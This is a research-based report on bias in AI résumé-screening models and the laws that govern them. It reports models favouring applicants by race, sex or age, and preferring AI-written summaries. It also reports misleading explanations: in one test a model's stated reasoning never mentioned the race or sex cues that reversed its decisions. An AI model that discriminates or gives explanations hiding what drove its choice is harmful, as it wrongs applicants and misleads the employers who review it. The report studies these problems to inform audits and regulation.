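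To test the call-centre company's model, a researcher could submit the same application under the names Todd Miller and Jamal Washington, then do the same with several hundred other applications. If the average scores differ by more than chance would explain, the names caused the difference, because nothing else changed. This is easier with software than with recruiters, who would notice if they received the same résumé repeatedly.

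A correspondence test measures the effect of the signal it changes, such as a name, but race can affect a score in other ways. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 real teaching applications, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the originals, the impact ratios barely changed. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex from what was left. A tool that ignores names could therefore pass a correspondence test and still give lower scores for a dialect or previous job that is more common in one group.

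A matched test also can't show whether real differences between groups' résumés matter for the job, or what recruiters do with the scores.

### Race and sex

Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants for 6,006 real entry-level jobs. The applicants in a pair had the same education and work history but different names. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. The table shows four of the models, with impact ratios calculated from the published rates.

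| Model | Release | Share advanced | Pairs where only the white name advanced | Pairs where only the Black name advanced | White rate minus Black rate, in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 1.00 |
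| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 0.98 |

Only pairs with different decisions affect the gap. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one that significantly favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

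A model can treat matched applicants differently and still show a gap near zero. GPT-5.4-mini made different decisions in 1,775 pairs, but the differences nearly cancelled out. For about one in six applicants it rejected, it advanced the matched applicant with a different name. Some of this may be random variation, which can persist even at a model's lowest randomness setting. Pairs with two names from the same group would have helped separate random variation from the effect of race, but the experiment had none.

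### Adding a real employer to the prompt

Most of these tests use short, artificial instructions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with a simple prompt of this kind and 111 real résumés from information technology workers. They also told the models not to discriminate, using four different wordings. In their main comparison, the racial gap in interview rates was under two percentage points for all four open models.

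They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black applicants by six to nine points when given details about Meta. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from two points to 11. Women also had an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when Karvonen and Marks added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, which suggests that those phrases don't explain the results.

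The models' explanations gave no sign of the bias. In one test, changing the signal of race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned either. An employer that read a sample of these explanations would probably conclude that the tool was fair.

Removing names may not solve the problem, because models can also react to a college. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Several models favoured applicants from the Black universities. Colleges differ in more than race, so the researchers also changed the models' internal activity to make them less sensitive to race:

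new activity = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v is the list of numbers that represents a model's activity at one point in its processing. The direction u separates texts about Black people from texts about white people, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. The formula moves every applicant to that midpoint. The researchers found u using separate texts that signalled race in ways other than college, yet the change also shrank the college gap, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

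The same method reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting tested, and lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. A vendor that runs an open model could use it, but an employer that rents a closed model can't, because the method requires changing the model's internal activity.

### Why the results point in different directions

Some experiments have found a large bias in favour of white applicants. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, by ranking résumés on how close their numbers were to those of the job description. Wilson, Sim and colleagues repeated the procedure with three such models in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). When white and Black applicants competed, white applicants took about 83% of the places in the top tenth of the ranking.

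The kind of model probably explains part of the difference, since ranking by similarity involves no instruction to be fair. The way this test signaled race may matter too. Black applicants' résumés named groups such as a Black student union, while white applicants' résumés named a student union without mentioning race. The extra word could have made a résumé less similar to the job description.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. This second stage can also change the model's racial bias. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after it. Gemma 3's gap in favour of white applicants fell from 7.1 points to 0.2, and Granite 4's went from 6.5 points in favour of white applicants to 1.0 in favour of Black applicants. Without those two models, however,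 the average change was close to zero.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in this later training explain why newer models no longer favour white names. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues tested eight early models, including Claude 2 and Claude Instant from 2023, and these generally rated women and minority applicants moderately higher than men and white applicants.

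Context is the best-supported explanation, because Karvonen and Marks changed the prompt while keeping the models and résumés the same. But context doesn't always matter. When Gaebler and colleagues replaced a diverse Texas school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, GPT-3.5's preferences stayed about the same. The other comparisons are between studies that differ in several ways, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

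An employer therefore can't assume that a published result applies to its own tool. It would have to test the exact model and instructions it uses, on applications for its own jobs. Bias in favour of Black or female applicants is also a legal risk, since Title VII protects white and male applicants too.

### Older applicants

The bias against older applicants is more consistent. Bone and colleagues had each model choose between two applicants for the same job, in 760 comparisons across 76 occupations. One applicant appeared in eight versions that differed in name and graduation year, and the model judged each version 20 times. All ten fully trained models chose the applicant less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 points, when the graduation year implied an age over 45 instead of under 35.

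The later stage of training seems to worsen the bias against older applicants. The bias grew in eight of the ten models, and by 3.6 points on average across all ten. Granite 4 had no age gap before this stage and a 10-point gap after it.

Part of the effect may be a reaction to missing years in the older applicant's work history, which was the same as the younger applicant's despite a graduation date decades earlier. A recruiter might also wonder about that gap.

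Bone and colleagues also measured how often the models rejected the same applicants. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. Coin tosses would have excluded about 1% of applicants. The models excluded 5.6% before the later training and 17.3% afterward. The fully trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones.

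Most of the increase isn't evidence of bias, because the fully trained models also paid more attention to whether skills and job titles matched the vacancy. Each excluded applicant also faced the same rival every time. A real applicant would meet different rivals at different employers, which should make rejection everywhere less likely. The age difference is still worrying, since employers that use different models could turn away the same older people.

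There is less evidence on disability. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Kamruzzaman and Kim that found models biased against applicants with disabilities.

### Models that prefer AI-written résumés

An applicant's choice of writing tool can have a much larger effect than their name. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, collected 2,245 résumés written by people before chatbots were common. Each AI model in the study wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, then chose between its own summary and the original, with neither labeled.

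The bias is the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the human-written one. After adjusting statistically for writing quality, this was 67% to 82% for the larger models. GPT-4o's figure of 82% means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time. The adjustments may have missed some real differences in quality, but three of the models also favoured their own summaries when human judges had preferred the human-written ones.

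Xu and colleagues call this self-preference, but it may partly be a preference for AI writing in general. When they compared summaries by different models, GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's more often than its own.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Five applicants each appeared twice, once with a summary written by a person and once with one written by the screening model, and the model chose four of the ten versions. Those with AI summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. In the paired tests, the models saw only the summaries, so a summary could have less effect within a whole résumé.

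Telling the models to ignore who had written the text reduced the bias from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3. A majority vote with two very small models cut GPT-4o's bias to 30%, but a vote with two coin tosses would have cut it to 41%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from adding models that can barely tell the summaries apart, and adding them would also make the screening less accurate.

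### When a person makes the final choice

Many employers say that a biased score does limited harm because a person makes the final decision. Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants for a job. Two applicants were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants chose without help in the first round and saw recommendations from a simulated AI in the other three.

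The table shows how often people chose two white applicants and one other, instead of the reverse, for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | Chose mostly white applicants |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favour white applicants | 75% |
| Recommend only white applicants | 90% |
| Moderately favour the others | 25% |
| Recommend only the others | 9% |

People had no clear racial preference of their own in this test, but they followed the AI's recommendations whichever group they favored. The 90% figure overstates the effect on each applicant, because every participant had to choose at least one applicant from each group. When the AI recommended only white applicants, participants chose about 95% of the white applicants and 55% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.58.

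In the study described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), obvious bias did little to stop people from following an AI's hiring recommendations. When the AI recommended candidates from only one group, people still followed it 85% to 91% of the time, and many who called the recommendations poor were influenced too. Lead author Kyra Wilson's statement that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious" therefore overstates how much obvious bias changed their decisions.

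The experiment made the AI easy to follow. Participants had to fill three places from four similar applicants, so the recommendation was a convenient way to break a tie, and ignoring it would not have produced better hires. They also had no job or reputation at stake. Recruiters might resist more if the AI rejected someone who was clearly better.

Professionals didn't do much better in the other large experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. Participants followed the two AIs' advice equally often, about 55% of the time. The fair AI reduced bias by sex but not by nationality. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, according to the European Commission's account of the study.

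Evidence from real recruiting is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency where Kaya works. An AI suggested 100 people for each vacancy, and recruiters could check the list or skip it and search for themselves. Kaya and Bogers divided the share of women in the CV database whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men.

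If recruiters had simply contacted the AI's top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when they skipped the list and 0.85 when they checked it and then searched further. Recruiters chose which lists to check, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. But the ratio also improved within the vacancies where they checked the list, from 0.71 for the AI's top suggestions to 0.79 for the people they contacted from the list.

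These ratios don't prove discrimination, because a database with many women in one field and many vacancies in another would also produce a low figure. The recruiters may have done better than the participants in the other experiments because they had a long list of suggestions and could look for people the AI had left out, unlike a recruiter who reads only the top of a ranking.

Human review is therefore a weak reason to exempt a tool from an audit. Under New York's rules, an employer may avoid an audit by giving a score no more weight than other criteria. But a recruiter who considers the score one factor among several may still follow it most of the time.

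### What an impact-ratio audit would have caught

The table shows the impact ratio that each effect would produce if the groups were otherwise identical. "Yes" means that an audit under Local Law 144 would report a ratio below 0.8.

| Effect | Impact ratio | Would the audit catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding models favour white over Black applicants | About 0.20 in the top tenth | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku favours women by 5.80 points | About 0.79 | Yes, narrowly |
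| GPT-3.5 Turbo favours white names by 2.12 points | 0.98 | No |
| GPT-5.4-mini makes different decisions in 7% of pairs | 1.00 | No |
| Company details create a 12-point racial gap | Below 0.8 only if the favoured group's rate is under 60% | Sometimes |
| One model picks older applicants 12.7 points less often | About 0.77 | No, because it doesn't cover age |
| Models prefer AI-written summaries | 1.00 if all groups use AI equally | No |
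| People follow an AI that recommends only white applicants | 0.58 for the people's choices | It would catch the AI's bias but not measure the people's choices |

An audit of the embedding models would use the median as the cutoff instead of the top tenth. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the ratio at the median would be about 0.50, which is still very low.

Real groups also differ in other ways, so an audit could miss even a large effect. Suppose 50 of the call-centre company's 100 applicants in group A pass. Group B's applicants are stronger, and 60 of 100 would pass if the model ignored their names. But the model lowers their scores because of their names, so only 50 pass. The impact ratio is 1.00, even though ten people have lost an interview.

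An auditor could find those ten people by scoring every real application again with the signals of race changed. Barach (2026) proposes such a check in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, and it needs only two scores per applicant. Barach tested it on census and criminal justice records, so it still needs a trial on real job applications. The check would also miss any signal of race that the auditor didn't think to change.

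## What evidence do other governments require?

None of the main laws that followed New York City's requires an employer to prove that an AI hiring tool predicts job performance before using it. New Jersey and California can require evidence that a tool is job-related, but only after someone has shown that it disadvantages a group. Colorado, Illinois and Connecticut mainly require employers to tell people about the tool. The European Union will require developers to document a tool's accuracy, but does not specify what they should measure it against.

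### New Jersey asks about the job

New Jersey's rules come closest to what industrial psychologists would want. The Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and interpret the state's existing discrimination law. Claims follow the same three steps as under federal law.

The rules define job-relatedness more fully than the federal statute does. A practice must have "a demonstrable relationship to successful performance of the job" and measure a person's fitness for that specific job. Each side needs empirical evidence, not speculation or anecdotes, for whatever it has to prove. If the call-centre company's model had a disparate impact, the company would need data linking the scores to the work of a phone agent.

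New Jersey also adopts the Uniform Guidelines and applies them to every characteristic that state law protects, including age and disability. The federal version leaves out age. Because the state's rules cite the 1978 text, they would probably stay in effect if the federal government rescinded its version, and an employer in New Jersey could still need the kind of validation study the Guidelines describe.

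Applicants can challenge a practice that an employer has approved or announced, even before a tool has rejected them, if evidence shows that the practice will predictably harm one group more than others. The rules also single out inadequately tested tools, such as facial analysis software that developers tried mostly on white people without disabilities and that may misread everyone else. This is more a warning than a duty to test, because the applicant still has to prove the disparate impact, and the data for doing so usually belong to the employer or vendor.

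An employer that buys a tool must take reasonable steps to make sure the tool complies. Even that may not protect the employer if the tool discriminates, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* (Boudjalis, 2026) reports that New Jersey confirmed in March 2026 that employers are responsible for vendors' tools.

### California weighs testing, or the lack of it

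Lawyers differently describe California's civil rights regulations, which took effect on 1 October 2025. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues write in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* that the regulations require anti-bias testing. The state's own summary, the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), lists no such duty.

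The regulations make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and what the employer did in response. Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025) tells employers that a bias audit can help them. Bloomberg Government's headline, *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits*, fairly describes the likely effect.

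If a rejected applicant sued the call-centre company in California and the company produced an audit with an impact ratio of 0.95, the applicant's lawyer could ask whether the audit covered the current version of the model, the company's own applicants and the cut-off of 70. An audit that used pooled data and the median would be weak on the last two points. If the audit had found a ratio of 0.43 and the company had ignored it, the audit would help the applicant. Employers in California, like those in New York, therefore have a reason to avoid creating evidence against themselves, but a California employer can't be sure that never testing is safer.

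A good bias test doesn't replace evidence of job-relatedness. California law, like federal law, already required that evidence for selection practices with adverse impact. Council members stressed that the regulations create no new law, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025), and left the legislature to decide how much liability developers should face.

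Employers must keep employment records, including data from automated decision systems, for at least four years. This requirement may matter more than the provision on testing, because an expert can use the inputs, scores and hiring decisions to calculate impact ratios long afterward, at the cut-off the employer actually used. If the employer has also kept performance ratings, the expert can check validity too. Vendors often hold this data, so an employer needs a contract that lets it keep or retrieve the data.

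The regulations could also affect game-based tests. A puzzle game that reveals information about a disability may be an unlawful medical inquiry, even if it predicts performance well.

### A second California rule, for tools that "work"

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. They cover only fairly large businesses, such as those with more than about $28 million in yearly revenue, and only tools that make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

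A covered business must normally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human reviewer. It need not offer either if it uses the tool solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

This exception comes closest of any of these laws to rewarding validity in advance. An employer relying on it could reasonably start with a validation study. But "works" is vague, and a business might argue that a tool works because recruiters like the people it picks. An employer without evidence can comply by offering human appeals, or avoid the privacy rules by having a trained recruiter properly review each application.

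In July 2026, California lawmakers were advancing bills that would require testing by both employers and developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

### Colorado replaced its law before it took effect

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 that would have required risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The AI company xAI sued in April, and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement that drops all three requirements, as Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* describes. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation.

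Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, does not require a bias test or evidence of validity. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers a tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring applicants.

Employers must give notice before using such a tool. If they reject someone, they have 30 days to describe in plain language what the tool contributed and explain how to get more information, including the tool's name, developer and version number. With the version number, an applicant could check whether an audit or validation study covered the model that scored her. She can also ask for corrections to inaccurate personal data, such as a wrong employment date, but not to scores or predictions. Where commercially reasonable, she can ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

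Developers must give employers a description of the tool's intended uses, known limitations and types of training data, and must tell them about important updates. Developers and employers must both keep records for three years. These documents could help an employer plan a validation study, but a developer could supply all of them without having compared any scores with job performance.

The law also gives developers a reason to seek evidence on whether their products can be defended. In a discrimination case under existing state law, a court would divide fault between the employer and the developer. A contract can't shift either side's own liability to the other unless the employer used the tool in a way the developer never intended.

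### When a recruiter has seen the score

The Colorado attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains that if a recruiter sees an applicant's score before or during the decision, the rules presume that the score influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the recruiter independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. Decisions that went against the tool's advice also count as evidence.

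New York does nearly the opposite: an employer there can avoid the law by giving the score no more weight than other criteria. The Colorado presumption fits the research better, because people in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues mostly followed the AI even when they could judge the applicants themselves. So a log showing that a recruiter spent ten minutes on each file would be weak evidence of independent judgment. Figures on how often recruiters advance low scorers and reject high scorers would be much better evidence.

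An applicant who asks for human review must get a confirmation within 10 days and a completed review within 45, and the employer may not use AI to help with the review.

Colorado's rules are not yet final, and a court order in xAI's case has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, an employer or developer usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The law covers housing, lending, insurance and several other fields as well as jobs. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee.

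### Illinois and Connecticut rely mostly on notice

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or from using zip codes as a stand-in for one. Employers must also give notice that they use AI. Foley's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment* points out that the law doesn't set out steps for preventing discrimination. Employers therefore have to decide for themselves whether to calculate impact ratios or run a validation study.

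It is also unclear what Illinois requires in a notice. In May, the state proposed rules that would have required employers to name the tool and its vendor, state its purpose and the kinds of personal data it uses, and keep records for four years, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The state temporarily withdrew the rules in June, but employers must still give notice, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026).

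From 1 October 2027, Connecticut's 2026 law will require notices when a tool's output is a substantial factor in an employment decision. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) lists what the notices must contain, including the tool's trade name, its purpose, the data it analyses and where the data come from. Earlier versions of the bill would also have made employers give the main reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators removed that requirement.

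Connecticut doesn't require bias audits, but like California, it lets courts and the state's human rights commission consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. Using an automated tool is not a defence. One part of the law, in force since October 2026, requires employers that give advance notice of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

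### The European Union: accurate at what?

The EU AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Most of its duties fall on the developer, before the product goes on sale. The developer must:

- use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for biases;
- document how it designed and tested the system, and what the system is meant to optimise;
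- reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions for employers;
- design the system so that a person can understand its output, override it and guard against relying on it too much.

The Act uses the word "validation" too, but in the machine-learning sense of checking and tuning a model during development. A tool could pass that kind of validation without any evidence that high scorers do better work.

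The duty of accuracy has a similar gap. A developer could train a model on recruiters' past decisions, find that it agrees with them 90% of the time, and truthfully report 90% accuracy, although this figure doesn't measure job performance. The Act sets no criterion for hiring tools, so the evidence a regulator can ask for depends largely on the purpose the developer declares. A regulator could ask for performance data if the developer sells the tool as a predictor of job success, but agreement with human sorters might be enough if the developer sells it as a way to sort applications by how well they match an advertisement.

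A less noticed provision, which requires developers to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure, could help. A company that treats clicks or interview invitations as a sign of talent would have to write that down, and a regulator could then challenge it. A psychologist would recognise this as the start of an argument about construct evidence.

For most hiring tools, the developer checks its own compliance without an outside auditor and keeps the documentation for the authorities, so applicants would see little of it. Employers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell candidates that it is being used.

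These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May, EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay them, as Goodwin notes, and the agreed date for employment systems is 2 December 2027. A separate ban on inferring emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job candidates, which rules out some older kinds of video-interview scoring even if they predict performance well.

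### What the British regulator found inside the tools

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its data protection regulator has audited companies that develop or provide AI for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. The audits ran from August 2023 to May 2024, and all the companies had agreed to take part. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. It published the overall results in November 2024 without naming the companies.

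Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. Some collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely. Many of the companies monitored accuracy and bias, but the auditors found cases where testing was lacking. The regulator said that better-than-random accuracy was not enough to show that a tool treats people fairly, and that guessed characteristics are not reliable enough for monitoring bias.

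New York's audit summaries would not have shown the filters or the excessive data collection, because neither appears in a table of selection rates. The British audits, however, give applicants no figures for any particular tool. Data protection law requires fair processing and, for risky uses of personal data, a written impact assessment, but it doesn't specifically require evidence about job performance.

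### The regimes compared

The table sorts the regimes by the main kind of evidence they require. Several require more than one kind, and nearly all require some form of notice.

| Main kind of evidence | Law and start date | What it asks for | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group outcome statistics | New York City, July 2023 | Yearly selection or scoring rates and impact ratios, before use | The public |
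| Group outcome statistics | California civil rights rules, October 2025 | No compulsory test, but testing or its absence counts in a dispute; four years of records | The state or a court, in a dispute |
| Job-relatedness | New Jersey, December 2025 | Empirical proof of a link to performance in the specific job, once someone has shown disparate impact | The state or a court, in a dispute |
| Job-relatedness | California privacy rules, January 2027 | That the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate, if the employer wants to skip opt-outs and appeals | Mainly regulators |
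| Technical accuracy | EU AI Act, December 2027 | Representative data, stated accuracy, documentation and human oversight, mostly before sale | Regulators; employers receive the instructions |
| Process documents | Colorado, January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Developers' descriptions, version records, explanations of rejections and evidence of human review | Rejected applicants and the attorney general |
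| Process documents | UK data protection law, already in force | Impact assessments, and fair and accurate processing | The regulator |
| Notice alone | Illinois, January 2026 | Notice that the employer uses AI; no set evidence, though discriminatory effects are unlawful | Employees and, under the withdrawn draft, applicants |
| Notice alone | Connecticut, October 2027 | Written notice about the tool and its data; courts may consider bias testing | Applicants and employees |

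New Jersey's law is the only one in the table whose text ties the evidence to success in a specific job. Under that law, as under federal law and California's older rule, an employer has to produce evidence only if its tool has a disparate impact. An employer could use the lottery described at the start and satisfy every US law in the table by giving the required notices and keeping the required records.

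### Too many laws, or too few?

Employers complain that these laws define the same tools differently. Suppose a recruiter at the call-centre company considers both the score and the résumé before deciding on each applicant. In New York the company may not need an audit, because the score doesn't outweigh everything else. California's privacy rules probably don't apply either, because a person is properly involved. Colorado law presumes that the score mattered. New Jersey's rules cover any software that aids a decision, so they apply whatever weight the recruiter gave the score.

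CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, argues that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's and that this will fragment compliance. It wanted Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a person keeps full authority over the decision. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that the state had published no figures on compliance costs and that its promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind it later. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Colorado instead adopted its rules six weeks before the law takes effect.

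The complaint about timing is good, although the court order has for now given employers some of the delay they wanted. The complaint about human authority is weaker because people readily follow recommendations.

In October, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay urged Colorado to strengthen its rules. More specifically, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, argues in a comment published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that a rejected applicant can't use a right to human review without knowing the grounds of the decision. Thornhill would therefore require employers to give reasons specific to that decision and to record what the reviewer considered. An applicant to the call-centre company could not learn from a general list of data categories whether she lost points for her answers or for a bad transcript.

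Advocates can also point to tools that pass one law's test but still create large gaps. In the Stanford study, the hiring platform's combined results could pass a New York audit. Yet the researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the system had recommended every racial group at the same rate, PYMNTS reports. That figure doesn't prove discrimination, but under New Jersey's rules a gap like this could require an employer to show that the tool is job-related.

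Much of the duplication is in the notices, whose content, timing and recipients differ by state. The states could agree on a common form without weakening anyone's protection. Because the underlying evidence overlaps, a vendor that kept versioned records, calculated group outcomes at the cut-offs actually used and compared scores with job performance could use the same file to defend itself in New Jersey, support its case in California and prepare most of its documentation for the EU.
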